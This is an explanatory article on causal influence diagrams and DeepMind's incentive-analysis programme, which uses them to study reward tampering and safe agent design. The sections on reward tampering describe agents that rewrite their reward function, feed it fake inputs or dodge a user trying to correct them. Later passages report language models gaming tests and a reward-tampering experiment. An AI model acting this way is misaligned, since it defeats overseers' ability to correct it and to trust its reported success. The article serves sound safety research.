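# Causal incentive analysis and causal influence diagrams at DeepMind and beyond

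## Causal graphs, influence diagrams and what an incentive is

Causal incentive analysis is a method for working out what an artificial agent would gain by learning or changing particular things in its surroundings, given its training objective. Tom Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind, the London AI company that became Google DeepMind in 2023, began the programme in 2019. In late 2020, Everitt and Ryan Carey of the University of Oxford founded the Causal Incentives Working Group, which brought in academics. They have applied the method to a series of training set-ups. Their main tool is the causal influence diagram (CID), a graph that shows an agent's decision, the information available to the agent, the things the decision affects and the quantity that counts as the agent's reward. It combines two older tools, the causal graph and the influence diagram.

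### Causal graphs

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly influences. It is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that the arrows have a direction and following them never leads back to the starting point. The nodes with arrows into X are the parents of X. A directed path from X to Y is a route that follows the arrows, and every node that can be reached from X by a directed path is a descendant of X. The graph is causal because its arrows describe the effects of intervening on a variable from outside. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defines the arrows so that an intervention on X affects its descendants but not its ancestors.

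Three nodes are enough for most of what follows. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, describes a contest in which two coin spins determine a prize: Spin 1 → Prize ← Spin 2. Suppose the player wins if the coins match. The graph splits the joint probability into one factor per node, each conditional on that node's parents:

P(spin 1, spin 2, prize) = P(spin 1) × P(spin 2) × P(prize | spin 1, spin 2).

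Before an observer knows whether the player won the prize, one coin carries no information about the other. Once the observer learns that the player won, they can work out the second coin from the first. D-separation is the general test for whether one variable can carry information about another, given what an observer already knows. A set Z of observed nodes d-separates two nodes if every path between them is blocked, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. Z blocks a path if it contains the middle node of a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) on that path. A collider (A → B ← C), such as the prize, also blocks a path unless Z contains B or one of its descendants.

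D-separated variables are independent, given Z, under every probability distribution that fits the graph. If some path stays open, the variables are dependent under at least one such distribution, but perhaps not under the one that actually holds. In the coin example, when both coins are fair, the player wins half the time whether Spin 1 lands heads or tails, so Spin 1 and Prize are independent even though an arrow joins them. If the second coin instead lands heads 60% of the time, the two variables are dependent, because the chance of winning is 0.6 after Spin 1 lands heads and 0.4 after it lands tails. A graph can therefore establish that variables are independent but not that they are dependent, and the same limit applies to the later theorems about incentives.

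Knowing that two things are correlated isn't enough to predict what happens if somebody changes one of them. David Heckerman and Ross Shachter give the standard illustration in *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994). If smoking causes lung cancer, starting to smoke raises the risk. If instead a gene causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke, starting to smoke makes no difference to the risk, though smokers still get more cancer. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose framework most of this literature follows, writes an intervention as do(X = x). One computes its effect by deleting the arrows into X, fixing X at x and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. A soft intervention instead replaces the rule by which X responds to its parents with another rule.

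Counterfactuals require still more information, because they concern what would have happened in a case whose outcome is already known. Answering them takes a structural causal model, in which each variable is a deterministic function of its parents and of a random input from outside the model. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) sets out the calculation in three steps, which the contest (with fair coins) can illustrate. The player spun heads on the first coin and won, and the question is whether the player would have won with tails.

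1. Abduction: use the evidence to update the outside inputs. The player won with heads, so the second coin landed heads.
2. Action: set Spin 1 to tails.
3. Prediction: work out the consequences. The coins no longer match and the player loses.

So the probability of winning in the counterfactual case is 0. It is 1/2 under the plain intervention do(Spin 1 = tails), which uses no evidence about how the game went. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) call the corresponding activities seeing, doing and imagining in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*.

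When we imagine what would have happened, data cannot always settle the answer. Suppose nobody ever sees the second coin. Records of the first coin and the prize fit the rule "win if the coins match" and the rule "win if the second coin lands heads" equally well, and experiments that force the first coin to one side cannot separate them either. Yet the two rules give opposite answers about whether the result would have changed if the first coin had landed tails instead of heads. The statistician Philip Dawid objected in 2002 that deterministic functions make modellers specify relationships about which they may know nothing, and that the arbitrary choice can change the answer. The objection is a good one, but it matters less for conclusions that rest on the arrows alone, as many in incentive analysis do.

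### Influence diagrams before 2019

Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, the discipline of helping people choose well under uncertainty. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention to the mid-1970s and recall the awkward decision trees it replaced. A tree grows exponentially because it needs a branch for every combination of choices and outcomes, while an influence diagram needs one node per variable. Ovals stand for chance variables, rectangles for decisions and a diamond for utility, the quantity the decision-maker cares about. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the decision-maker will know that variable's value when choosing. An arrow from a variable into a chance node means only that the first is relevant to the probabilities of the second.

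The arrows left out of a graph are often the informative part. Shachter recounts that for years the accepted model of bidding for contracts contained a hidden assumption that once a company knows its own bid, its competitors' bids give it no new information about the contract's value. In fact, low bids from rivals suggest that the contract is worth less than the company thinks. Oil companies had overpaid by many millions of dollars for leases on the Gulf Coast before three analysts found the mistake in 1971. A graph shows the assumption as a missing connection, which anyone can question.

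Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, gave each of several decision-makers their own decision and utility nodes in a shared graph. In their example, Alice is planning a patio and can poison her neighbour Bob's tree, which blocks the view of the ocean. Bob cannot detect the poison, but he can see whether the tree looks sick and can pay for a tree doctor. To decide well, Alice has to know Bob's rule for calling the doctor, because it affects the chance that the tree dies. Bob can ignore Alice's rule because he sees the state of the tree, and given that state, the poisoning has no further effect on whether it dies. Koller and Milch called Alice's kind of dependence on Bob's rule strategic relevance, and proved that a test much like d-separation detects it.

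Koller and Milch's motive was computational. Suppose a road reaches n landowners in turn, and each sees only what stands on the two plots just to the north before building. The diagram for this game grows in proportion to n, while the game tree grows exponentially. In asymmetric games, however, the game tree can be smaller than the diagram. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) credits Koller and Milch with the first synthesis of Pearl's account of causation and game theory. That seems generous because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, paths between the non-decision variables in these diagrams need not be causal.

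### What a causal reading adds

Decision analysts had mostly avoided causal language, which Heckerman and Shachter attributed largely to the lack of a precise definition. The pair used a variant of the coin game to show what could go wrong. A player bets heads or tails on the toss of a fair coin. If the modeller leaves the coin out of the diagram, the chance of winning is 1/2 for either bet, so a valid influence diagram needs no arrow from the bet to the win. Yet changing the bet changes whether the player wins. Heckerman and Shachter reserved the name "causal influence diagram" for diagrams that avoid this problem, in which fixing a node's parents fixes the node, whatever the decisions. The term is about 25 years older than DeepMind's programme.

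Their condition constrains only what lies downstream of a decision. Everitt and colleagues asked for more in 2019: every arrow between variables in the environment must be causal. The running example in their paper shows why that is worth having. A machine learning system recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. It cannot observe how active the user is, only the step count from a fitness tracker. Activity causes steps. For the narrow purpose of finding the best recommendation, though, an analyst could draw that arrow backwards, because

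P(activity) × P(steps | activity) = P(steps) × P(activity | steps).

The backwards graph has a directed path from step count through activity to fitness. Read causally, it implies that shaking the tracker to raise the step count would make the user fitter. Reversing the arrow between step count and activity removes that path, and the graph can then be used to work out which variables someone could affect by changing another.

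A fully causal diagram also lets an analyst ask about control over any variable without first adding a decision node for it. Heckerman and Shachter would have objected to this. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), they made causal claims only relative to a stated set of decisions, partly because it can be unclear what it means to intervene on a variable such as someone's sex. This isn't a problem for a thermostat or a step counter, but it is for a person's race or gender, which some of the programme's own examples use as variables.

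### A one-step decision problem

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives information about the state of its environment and takes an action. The state then changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward.

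*Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, represents a single step of this process with four nodes. The agent could be, for example, a heating controller.

- S₁, a chance node, is the state at the start: the temperature of the room.
- A₁, a decision node, is the action: heater on or off.
- S₂, a chance node, is the state afterwards: the temperature an hour later.
- R₂, a utility node, is the reward: high if the room ends up comfortable.

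Arrows run from S₁ and A₁ to S₂ because the later temperature depends on the earlier one and on the heater. Another arrow runs from S₂ to R₂ because the reward depends on the later temperature. The remaining arrow, S₁ → A₁, is an information link, usually drawn as a dotted line. It means that the controller has a thermometer. If this link were removed, the controller would have to choose A₁ without knowing the temperature.

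The diagram contains no numbers. To add them, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) in *Agent Incentives* attach a function and a random input to the nodes, as in a structural causal model. Only the decision node has no function until the agent supplies one, which is its policy. They call the result a structural causal influence model (SCIM) and credit Dawid with the original idea. Plugging in a policy turns the SCIM into an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and counterfactuals work as before.

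### Incentives

Suppose the room is cold or comfortable with equal probability. Heating makes a cold room comfortable and a comfortable room too hot. With the heater off, nothing changes. The reward is 1 if the room ends up comfortable and 0 otherwise. A controller with a thermometer can earn 1 every time by heating only when the room is cold. Without the thermometer, no policy averages more than 1/2. Knowing the temperature is therefore worth 1/2, so the controller has an incentive to find it out.

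If the reward is instead for saving electricity, leaving the heater off is optimal at any temperature, so the thermometer has no value. The thermometer also has no value under the original reward if the heater is disconnected. The controller itself can be the same in all these cases.

Throughout the programme, an agent has an "incentive" to know or control a variable if doing so would raise the best expected utility it can achieve, which depends on both its objective and its environment. Decision analysts had long calculated these gains to advise clients, for example on whether to buy a market survey. Everitt and colleagues describe their own use as an inversion, because they use the diagram to predict how a trained system will behave rather than to improve a person's decision. By 2021 they had refined the idea of an incentive into four concepts, which distinguish, for instance, between variables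 an agent would benefit from controlling and those it is also able to control.

The heating calculation did not depend on the controller's code. A lookup table and a large neural network would both have to respond to the temperature to earn the full reward. An analyst can therefore study incentives without inspecting the system's internals, using an objective that the developers wrote down and a causal structure that they can often sketch. Everitt and colleagues argue that the graph alone is often enough to infer incentives, and that inferring them is often impossible without knowing the causal relationships.

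It is less clear how far these conclusions apply to real systems. They concern optimal policies, and a half-trained controller may ignore its thermometer. Everitt and colleagues concede in their 2019 paper that perfect rationality is almost always an unrealistic assumption, but defend it as the limit that behaviour approaches as intelligence increases. The graph alone can also overstate an incentive, just as the arrow in the coin contest allowed a dependence that fair coins removed. Finally, drawing the right graph does require some knowledge of how the system learns, because the same task can have different diagrams, with different incentives, under different training algorithms.

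## The first DeepMind papers and the analysis of reward tampering, 2019 to 2021

The programme grew out of a worry that a reinforcement learning agent might maximise its reward by interfering with the reward signal. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) classified the ways such an agent's goal can differ from its designer's. They considered reward functions that a programmer writes in advance, rewards that a person gives, and reward functions that the agent learns as it goes. Marcus Hutter worked at the Australian National University, and Everitt worked both there and at DeepMind.

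Standard models of reinforcement learning place the agent outside its environment. Everitt and Hutter instead drew the agent's policy as a node in a causal graph, with arrows into it from the state of the world and from the agent's earlier actions, so that an agent could damage or rewrite itself. Whether such an agent resists correction turned out to depend on whether it allows for later changes to its policy when it plans. A "self-corruption aware" agent predicts the consequences of do(πₜ = π), meaning that it adopts policy π now and allows for the chance that something changes the policy later. An unaware agent ignores that chance, because it predicts the consequences of fixing the policy at π for every later step too.

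These were plain causal graphs, without decision or utility nodes. By January 2019, when Everitt gave the Cambridge talk *Observation and Intervention Incentives in Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, 2019), he had moved to influence diagrams. He used them to ask what a system would gain by observing more than it already does, and by controlling more than its own actions. The answers were meant to show designers which information and which points of influence need extra protection.

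### Observing and controlling

Everitt, Pedro Ortega, Elizabeth Barnes and Shane Legg answered both questions for diagrams with a single decision in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, the 2019 paper that used the fitness tracker example. They said an agent has an observation incentive for a variable X when X has positive value of information, as the temperature did for the heating controller.

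The test for whether observing X has value uses d-separation. Observing X is worthless if the decision, together with everything else the agent observes before making it, d-separates X from every utility node that the decision can affect. If some path stays open, observing X has value under at least one assignment of probabilities.

In the fitness example, the step count passes the test because it carries information about physical activity, which affects fitness. Suppose the tracker also reports a walking distance estimated from the step count. Once the system has the step count, the distance adds no information, so the system can ignore it.

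An intervention incentive on X is a positive value of control, meaning that the agent could score higher if it could also replace the rule that generates X. To test for it, an analyst first deletes the information links from worthless observations, such as the walking distance, and then looks for a directed path from X to a utility node. Physical activity has such a path that avoids the decision, so the system would gain from controlling activity directly. The tracker's firmware also has a path to a utility node, but it runs through the step count and the system's own recommendation, so better firmware helps only by making the system better informed.

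The two incentives usually occur together, but not always. For example, dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise, so seeing them could be useful, but dirtying them without exercising would not improve anyone's fitness. Both tests are sound and complete for problems with a single decision.

Everitt and colleagues applied the observation test to a dispute about admissions at Berkeley, where men had a higher admission rate because women applied to more competitive departments. They imagined two universities that both consider an applicant's choice of department. One does so to fill each department with the right number of students, and the other uses the choice as a proxy for gender to skew its intake. The causal path from gender to admission is the same in both, but only the second university can have an observation incentive for gender. The test is more practical for machine learning systems,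 because developers know what they trained a system to optimise, while an outsider may not know a real university's objective.

The other application was a question-answering system that is rewarded for correct predictions. If people read its answers, there is a causal path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. For example, a trusted system that predicts a company's bankruptcy might cause the bankruptcy and be rewarded for a correct prediction. Stuart Armstrong had proposed a remedy called the counterfactual oracle, which flips a coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is always zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with the truth to set the reward. In the diagram, there is no arrow into the reward on heads and no arrow from the answer to the world on tails, so the system can never increase its reward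 by influencing the world through its answer.

The working group now lists the 2019 paper as superseded. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explained that its definitions count events the agent has no way to bring about. Under the 2019 definitions, a chess program always has an intervention incentive for its opponent's immediate resignation, and a pilot has an observation incentive for altitude even if the altitude sensors are beyond repair. The definitions are therefore too broad for predicting behaviour. The 2020 paper proposed narrower concepts, which *Agent Incentives* (2021) revised again and presented alongside the value of information and the value of control.

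The older concepts are still useful when the diagram might be wrong. Players of *Super Mario* have found sequences of moves that run arbitrary code from inside the game, and few modellers would have included this route to the score in a diagram. To guard against such surprises, an analyst has to ask what an agent would gain from controlling, including things it supposedly cannot affect.

### Two proposals for learning what people want

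By 2019 several groups had proposed ways to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The proposals used different concepts and were hard to compare. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) redrew the main ones in a common notation. Two of them, reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), have an agent learn a person's preferences while it acts.

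Both diagrams repeat the heating controller's pattern of state, action and reward over several steps, and add a node for the human's preferences, which the agent cannot observe. In reward modelling, an arrow runs from the preferences to the human's feedback, which also depends on what the agent has done so far. Arrows run from the feedback to later rewards, because a model trained on the feedback computes those rewards. In CIRL, an arrow runs directly from the preferences to every reward, and the agent watches the human's actions in the shared environment for evidence of the preferences.

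| | Reward modelling | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| What the human supplies | Feedback on the agent's behaviour | Actions in the shared environment |
| What that directly affects | Later rewards | The next state, and what the agent knows |
| What determines the reward | A model trained on the feedback | The human's actual preferences |
| Whether the agent sees its rewards | Yes | No |

In reward modelling, a directed path runs from the agent's action to the feedback and on to the agent's later reward, so the agent may have an incentive to influence the feedback. In CIRL, no arrow enters the human's preferences, so the agent cannot change what counts as success. A drawback is that the agent may not know how well it did even after the episode ends.

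The same notation covered debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, and several other proposals, though it suited some better than others. Eric Drexler's "comprehensive AI services" is a large collection of narrow systems, which Everitt and colleagues conceded does not fit naturally into a picture of agents with goals. The diagrams also show little about limited rationality or inputs designed to fool a system.

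### Tampering with the reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), the longest of the early papers, replaced the 2018 report on the same subject and was later published in the journal *Synthese*. It distinguished the reward that designers intend from the reward that the agent receives. A reward function, usually a computer program, produces the received reward from information about the state of the world. An agent can tamper with the function or with the information that goes into it.

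An agent can also exploit a badly chosen reward function without either kind of tampering, by doing something the function rewards but its designers did not mean to encourage. Everitt and colleagues excluded this "gaming" from most of their analysis, so their remedies do not address how to write a good reward function.

Their model gives the reward at time t as Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state and Θₜ stands for the reward function in force at that time. The designers hope the agent will earn reward by changing the world, along the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂. But if actions can also affect the reward function, there is a second path, A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. The agent may then have what the paper calls an instrumental goal to tamper, meaning that it can change the function and that doing so raises its reward. As before, the path shows only that the incentive is possible.

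A small grid world illustrates the problem. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and the designers want only diamonds there. The reward is

Rₜ = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

By mistake, the agent starts with θ_rock = 1 and θ_diamond = −1, so it earns reward for rocks. If it passes the user, the user corrects both values. The agent can also step on two special tiles, each of which flips the sign of one parameter. With one rock and one diamond to deliver, the agent can earn a reward of at most 1 per time step under the corrected function, but it can earn 2 if it sets both parameters to 1.

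Everitt and colleagues worked out what an optimal agent of each of five designs would do.

| Design | How the agent scores a plan | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | By the rewards it would receive | Sets both parameters to 1 and collects everything |
| Current reward function, foreseeing changes | By today's function, expecting its later choices to follow whatever function is then in force | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
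| Current reward function, ignoring changes | By today's function, as if its later choices would follow it too | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds |
| Direct learning | By its beliefs about the intended reward | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual | By the function that would be in force if it had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the user's correction and collects diamonds |

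Jürgen Schmidhuber had suggested in 2007 that programs able to rewrite any part of their own code should use their current reward function. At time k, the agent simulates possible futures and scores them with Θₖ, the function it has now. Installing a more generous function no longer helps, because the agent scores the results with its current one. The agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over future times t, whereas a standard agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ).

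This creates a new difficulty, because if the reward function changes, the agent's later choices will serve a different goal from its earlier ones. It might push rocks into the goal area for a while and then push them out again. An agent that foresees this has a reason to protect its reward function, which controls what it will do later. This incentive follows the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that AI systems would tend to preserve their goals for this reason. In the grid, such an agent dodges the person trying to correct it.

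An agent can ignore the change and plan as though it would keep control, with its present goal, for the rest of the episode. This is the 2018 report's "unaware" agent, and it resembles an idea that Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had used to make agents safe to interrupt. The path through Θ₂ disappears from the agent's planning problem, so it gains nothing by resisting or seeking correction. It succeeds in the grid only because its ordinary route takes it past the user.

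Designers therefore have to choose between an agent that guards its reward function against accidents and one that lets people change it, and they may do so without noticing. Everitt and colleagues point to evidence that some versions of SARSA, an algorithm that learns the value of actions given how the agent will actually behave afterwards, may account for changes to the reward function by default. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best available action next, may ignore them.

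These results rest on assumptions that correspond to missing arrows.

- The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect it, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- It must carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise an agent might alter it to see how the user reacts. An agent that ignores changes does not need this assumption, because it does not expect to see later reward functions.
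- It must judge states of the world, and not which reward function is in force. A function that paid a bonus for its own survival would bring the problem straight back.

The privacy assumption seems the most fragile, since developers routinely inspect the systems they train and act on what they find.

Direct learning, such as CIRL, removes the separate reward function. The agent tries to maximise the intended reward and treats whatever the user provides as evidence about it. Under similar assumptions, every path from that evidence to the reward runs through the agent's later actions, so the agent can gain only by making the evidence more informative. This incentive can still be harmful, because forcibly interrogating the user would also make the evidence more informative.

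The agent also needs a rule for how people's preferences produce the evidence. It never observes the true preferences, so it cannot learn this rule from data, and a designer has to supply it. The usual rule assumes that people act more or less rationally to get what they want, which does not describe evidence that the agent has already corrupted. If the rule is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as noise.

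The counterfactual design avoids specifying that rule, provided that the agent can learn how the user updates the reward function and that this process works the same way in the real and imagined cases. But the agent may disregard a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy, such as one made in response to something the agent really did. Everitt and colleagues suggested a combination in which the agent learns about the intended reward but ignores possible changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that returns the current reward function, and the agent has no incentive to stop this.

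### Tampering with the inputs

An agent can also give the reward function false inputs without changing the function itself. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. In a second version of the grid, the reward function counts the diamonds visible in the goal area, and the agent can attach fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the highest reward by covering its whole view with fakes and then walking to the goal. The causal path runs from the action to the relationship between world and observation, then to the observation, then to the reward.

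If the agent and the reward function share a camera, there is some natural protection against tampering, because an agent that blocks the reward function's view also blocks its own, but this protection is lost if they use separate sensors.

One remedy is to base the agent's reward on its complete history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a reward function that rewards only following that policy. In the grid, it would reward an agent for moving up once, moving right and stopping. This is nearly useless because, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, anyone who knew the right policy could program it directly. The remedy also fails if the agent tampers with the reward function, because the original function no longer determines the reward once the agent has replaced it.

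Bill Hibbard made a more promising proposal in 2012, which was to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its raw observations. An agent that has taped fake diamonds to its lens can still keep track of where the real ones are, and it has a reason to do so if it must predict what it will see when the fakes come off.

The predictive model that produces the beliefs then becomes the weak point. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and an updated model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that foresees such updates may try to prevent them, but one that ignores them has no incentive to do so, as long as the predictive model is private and the reward function stays fixed. Belief-based rewards also require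 observations that at least sometimes reveal whether the task is getting done, and a reward function that interprets the beliefs correctly, which is difficult with a large neural network.

In an accompanying post, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter argued that a clear design principle, matched to a precisely stated problem, saves people from having to guess which agents are safe. The paper achieves this for idealised agents. Its evidence consists of diagrams, arguments and pseudo-code, and its conclusion lists practical algorithms and experiments as the next step.

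### Does a trained system pursue reward?

All of this assumes an agent that maximises reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argued that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such an agent. By his test, a "reward optimizer" reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

Turner argues that reward changes the network during training so that the computations that led to the reward become more likely to occur again. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to find rubbish and throw it away. If the robot later works out that the button controls its training, it need not have any motive to press it. Pressing the button would change what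 the robot cares about and so make it worse at clearing rubbish.

Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing systems that seek reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue it as such. Training also selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then its behaviour is consistent with seeking reward, seeking the goal or seeking red things. Mathematical guarantees that an algorithm will find the reward-maximising policy don't show that real systems will seek reward, because the guarantees require much more exploration than a real system could survive.

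Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind had anticipated part of this objection. They called the agent's utility "a kind of fiction" when training has finished and the system no longer receives any reward. They argued that the system still acts as if it were maximising the reward it had in training, and that this is enough for prediction. But Turner's red object shows the limit of this defence. An "as if" description is reliable in situations like those in training, where reward and task coincide. They separate when tampering is possible, and if the system never met such a situation in training, its behaviour there is little guide to what it would do.

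The objection has much less force against agents that plan. In the reward tampering paper's pseudo-code, the agent predicts the reward of each possible policy and picks the policy with the highest. Such an agent targets reward by construction. Everitt and colleagues defined a reinforcement learning agent as one that optimises a reward signal, and their claims depend on that definition. Turner allows that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans in this way, would seize control of its reward, but he doubts that real training produces anything close to it. In 2023 he added a note limiting his essay to policy-gradient methods without a planning model. The essay *two notions of a goal* distinguishes systems that stop learning when they are deployed from those that, like people, keep learning. After deployment, systems of the first kind only choose actions, while feedback continues to shape what the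 others aim for.

Another reply accepts Turner's account of training. If an agent stumbles on a way to tamper while it is still learning, and tampering is rewarded, training will strengthen whatever led to it. A design that never rewards tampering removes that reinforcement, whether or not the system has any notion of reward. On this reading, incentive analysis is a better guide to what training will encourage than to what a trained system will do in a new situation. In *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues from the working group later drew a similar distinction between reward hacking, where a system optimises a faulty objective without doing the intended task, and misgeneralisation, where it extrapolates from possibly correct feedback in an unintended way.

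Most of the evidence that has since come from language models is about gaming. By 2025, leading models often found unintended ways to satisfy a specification, for example by writing a program that returns the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem. Under the 2019 paper's definitions, this is gaming because the tests still work as designed, whereas rewriting the tests would be tampering. Turner said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, cut corners more than any other deployed model he had used. MONA, a training method that Google DeepMind researchers published the same year, addresses gaming that takes several steps.

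*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) tested directly for reward tampering. Anthropic trained a model on a series of increasingly serious opportunities to cheat, then gave it access to its own reward function. The model altered the function in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner takes this as support for his view, but current models are much more capable, so a low rate in 2024 is weak evidence about them.

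Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. He had assumed that a system would develop other goals long before it could think about reward. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before its reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about pursuing reward from the start. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer unprompted. A published demonstration would prove him wrong if the system chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time, across varied settings, and tried to influence the reward signal itself. A model's written reasoning won't be enough to show whether it is a reward optimizer. A model that writes about getting a high reward may value reward, want it for some further purpose, be repeating what its training text said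 about AI, or just mean that it is trying to do well.

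## Four kinds of incentive and how to read them from a graph, 2020 to 2022

The two narrower concepts that Carey and colleagues proposed in 2020 cover the changes in the world that an agent will respond to and the variables it will influence to score higher. *Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective*, which Everitt and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2021, defines these two concepts, the value of information, and the value of control, and gives a test on the graph for each of the four. It proves that each test is sound and complete for diagrams with one decision, meaning that the test never misses an incentive and rules out every incentive that the arrows alone can rule out.

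### The model and a running example

The definitions use the structural causal influence model (SCIM), which adds functions and random inputs to the diagram. Each variable takes finitely many values, and the random inputs are independent. The decision also has a random input, which lets the agent randomise. Given a policy, the random inputs determine the value of every variable. The closest earlier model, a form of influence diagram due to Ronald Howard, supported counterfactuals only for variables downstream of the decision, so it could not represent how a decision responds to its causes.

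*Agent Incentives* describes a system that recommends posts to a user and is rewarded for clicks. The paper's diagram has no numbers, but suppose its five nodes work as follows.

- **Original opinion** (chance): strong or moderate, with equal probability.
- **Model** (chance): the system's estimate of the original opinion, which is always right.
- **Post** (decision): calm or provocative. The system sees the model before it chooses.
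- **Later opinion** (chance): strong after a provocative post, and the same as the original opinion after a calm one.
- **Click** (utility): 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. The chance of a click is 0.5 for a calm post. For a provocative post it is 0.7 if the later opinion is strong and 0.4 if it is moderate.

The click depends on the post and the later opinion, so arrows run from both into the utility node. To write the chances of a click as a function, let the click's random input be a number from 1 to 10. The user then clicks on a calm post if the number is 5 or lower.

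A provocative post makes any user's opinion strong, so it always has a 0.7 chance of a click, against 0.5 for a calm post. The only optimal policy is to show everyone the provocative post.

### Value of information

Write V for the highest expected utility that any policy can reach. The value of information of a variable X is

V(with the arrow X → D) − V(without the arrow X → D),

where D is the decision. X cannot be downstream of D, because the extra arrow would then create a cycle. In the recommender, the model has no value of information. The system earns 0.7 by showing everyone the provocative post, and it can do that without knowing anything about the user.

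The definition assumes the agent keeps its other observations. If a heating controller has two identical thermometers, neither has any value of information, although losing both would make the controller perform worse.

The graphical test is still the d-separation test from 2019. A variable passes if it has an open path to a utility that the decision can affect. In the recommender, an open path runs from the model back to the original opinion, then to the later opinion and the click. The model can therefore have value in this graph, even though it has none with these numbers.

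To prove that the test is sound, Everitt and colleagues take an optimal policy and construct a new one that doesn't depend on any observation that fails the test. The new policy chooses what the old one would have chosen if those observations had taken one fixed set of values. It does just as well because, given the remaining observations and the decision, the omitted ones carry no information about any utility that the decision can affect.

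This argument removes all the failing observations at once. The case of the two thermometers doesn't make this unsafe, because both thermometers pass the graphical test. The temperature is unobserved, so each thermometer has an open path to the utility through the temperature. A thermometer would fail the test only if the graph alone made its reading redundant, regardless of the numbers in the model.

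Completeness requires a proof that whenever a path is open, some choice of functions makes the observation valuable. Showing that the observation and the utility are dependent isn't enough, because a forecast can predict how good a harvest will be without changing what the farmer should plant. Nielsen and Jensen overlooked this gap in an attempted proof in 1999, and Everitt and colleagues closed it with a construction that resembles a cipher.

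Suppose S₀ and S₁ are independent random signs, each +1 or −1. The agent observes W = S₀ and O = S₀ × S₁, and its utility is S₁ × D. To score 1, it must choose D equal to S₁, which it can always compute as W × O. If it sees only O, it learns nothing about S₁, and its expected utility is 0 whatever it does. Observing W therefore raises its expected utility from 0 to 1, even though W alone carries no information about S₁ either. On the graph, the open path from W to the utility runs through the collider O, which the agent observes. Longer paths need more signs, but the agent still recovers the last one by multiplying everything it sees. Two other groups independently proved completeness for a single decision in 2020.

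### Response incentives

A variable X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. A policy responds to X if, for some setting ε of the random inputs and some value x,

D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε),

where D_x is the decision the agent would have made after an intervention that sets X to x. The policy stays fixed during the intervention, so the question is how an already trained agent would react, and not how it would retrain.

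A response incentive differs from the value of information. Suppose an overnight frost has cooled a room, and affects the room's future temperature only through its present one. A heating controller with a thermometer would gain nothing from also learning about the frost. Yet the frost has a response incentive, because the controller would have left the heater off after a mild night. Conversely, the controller would benefit from knowing whether somebody is about to open a window, but it cannot respond to this if nothing it observes depends on whether they are.

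A variable can have a causal path to an agent's decision even if the agent has no reason to respond to it. The test for response incentives therefore uses the pruned graph from 2019, which leaves out arrows into the decision from observations that fail the d-separation test. Suppose the fitness tracker calculates walking distance from the step count and a stride-length setting. The setting has a directed path to the system's calorie recommendation through the distance, but pruning removes that path by deleting the arrow from the distance to the recommendation.

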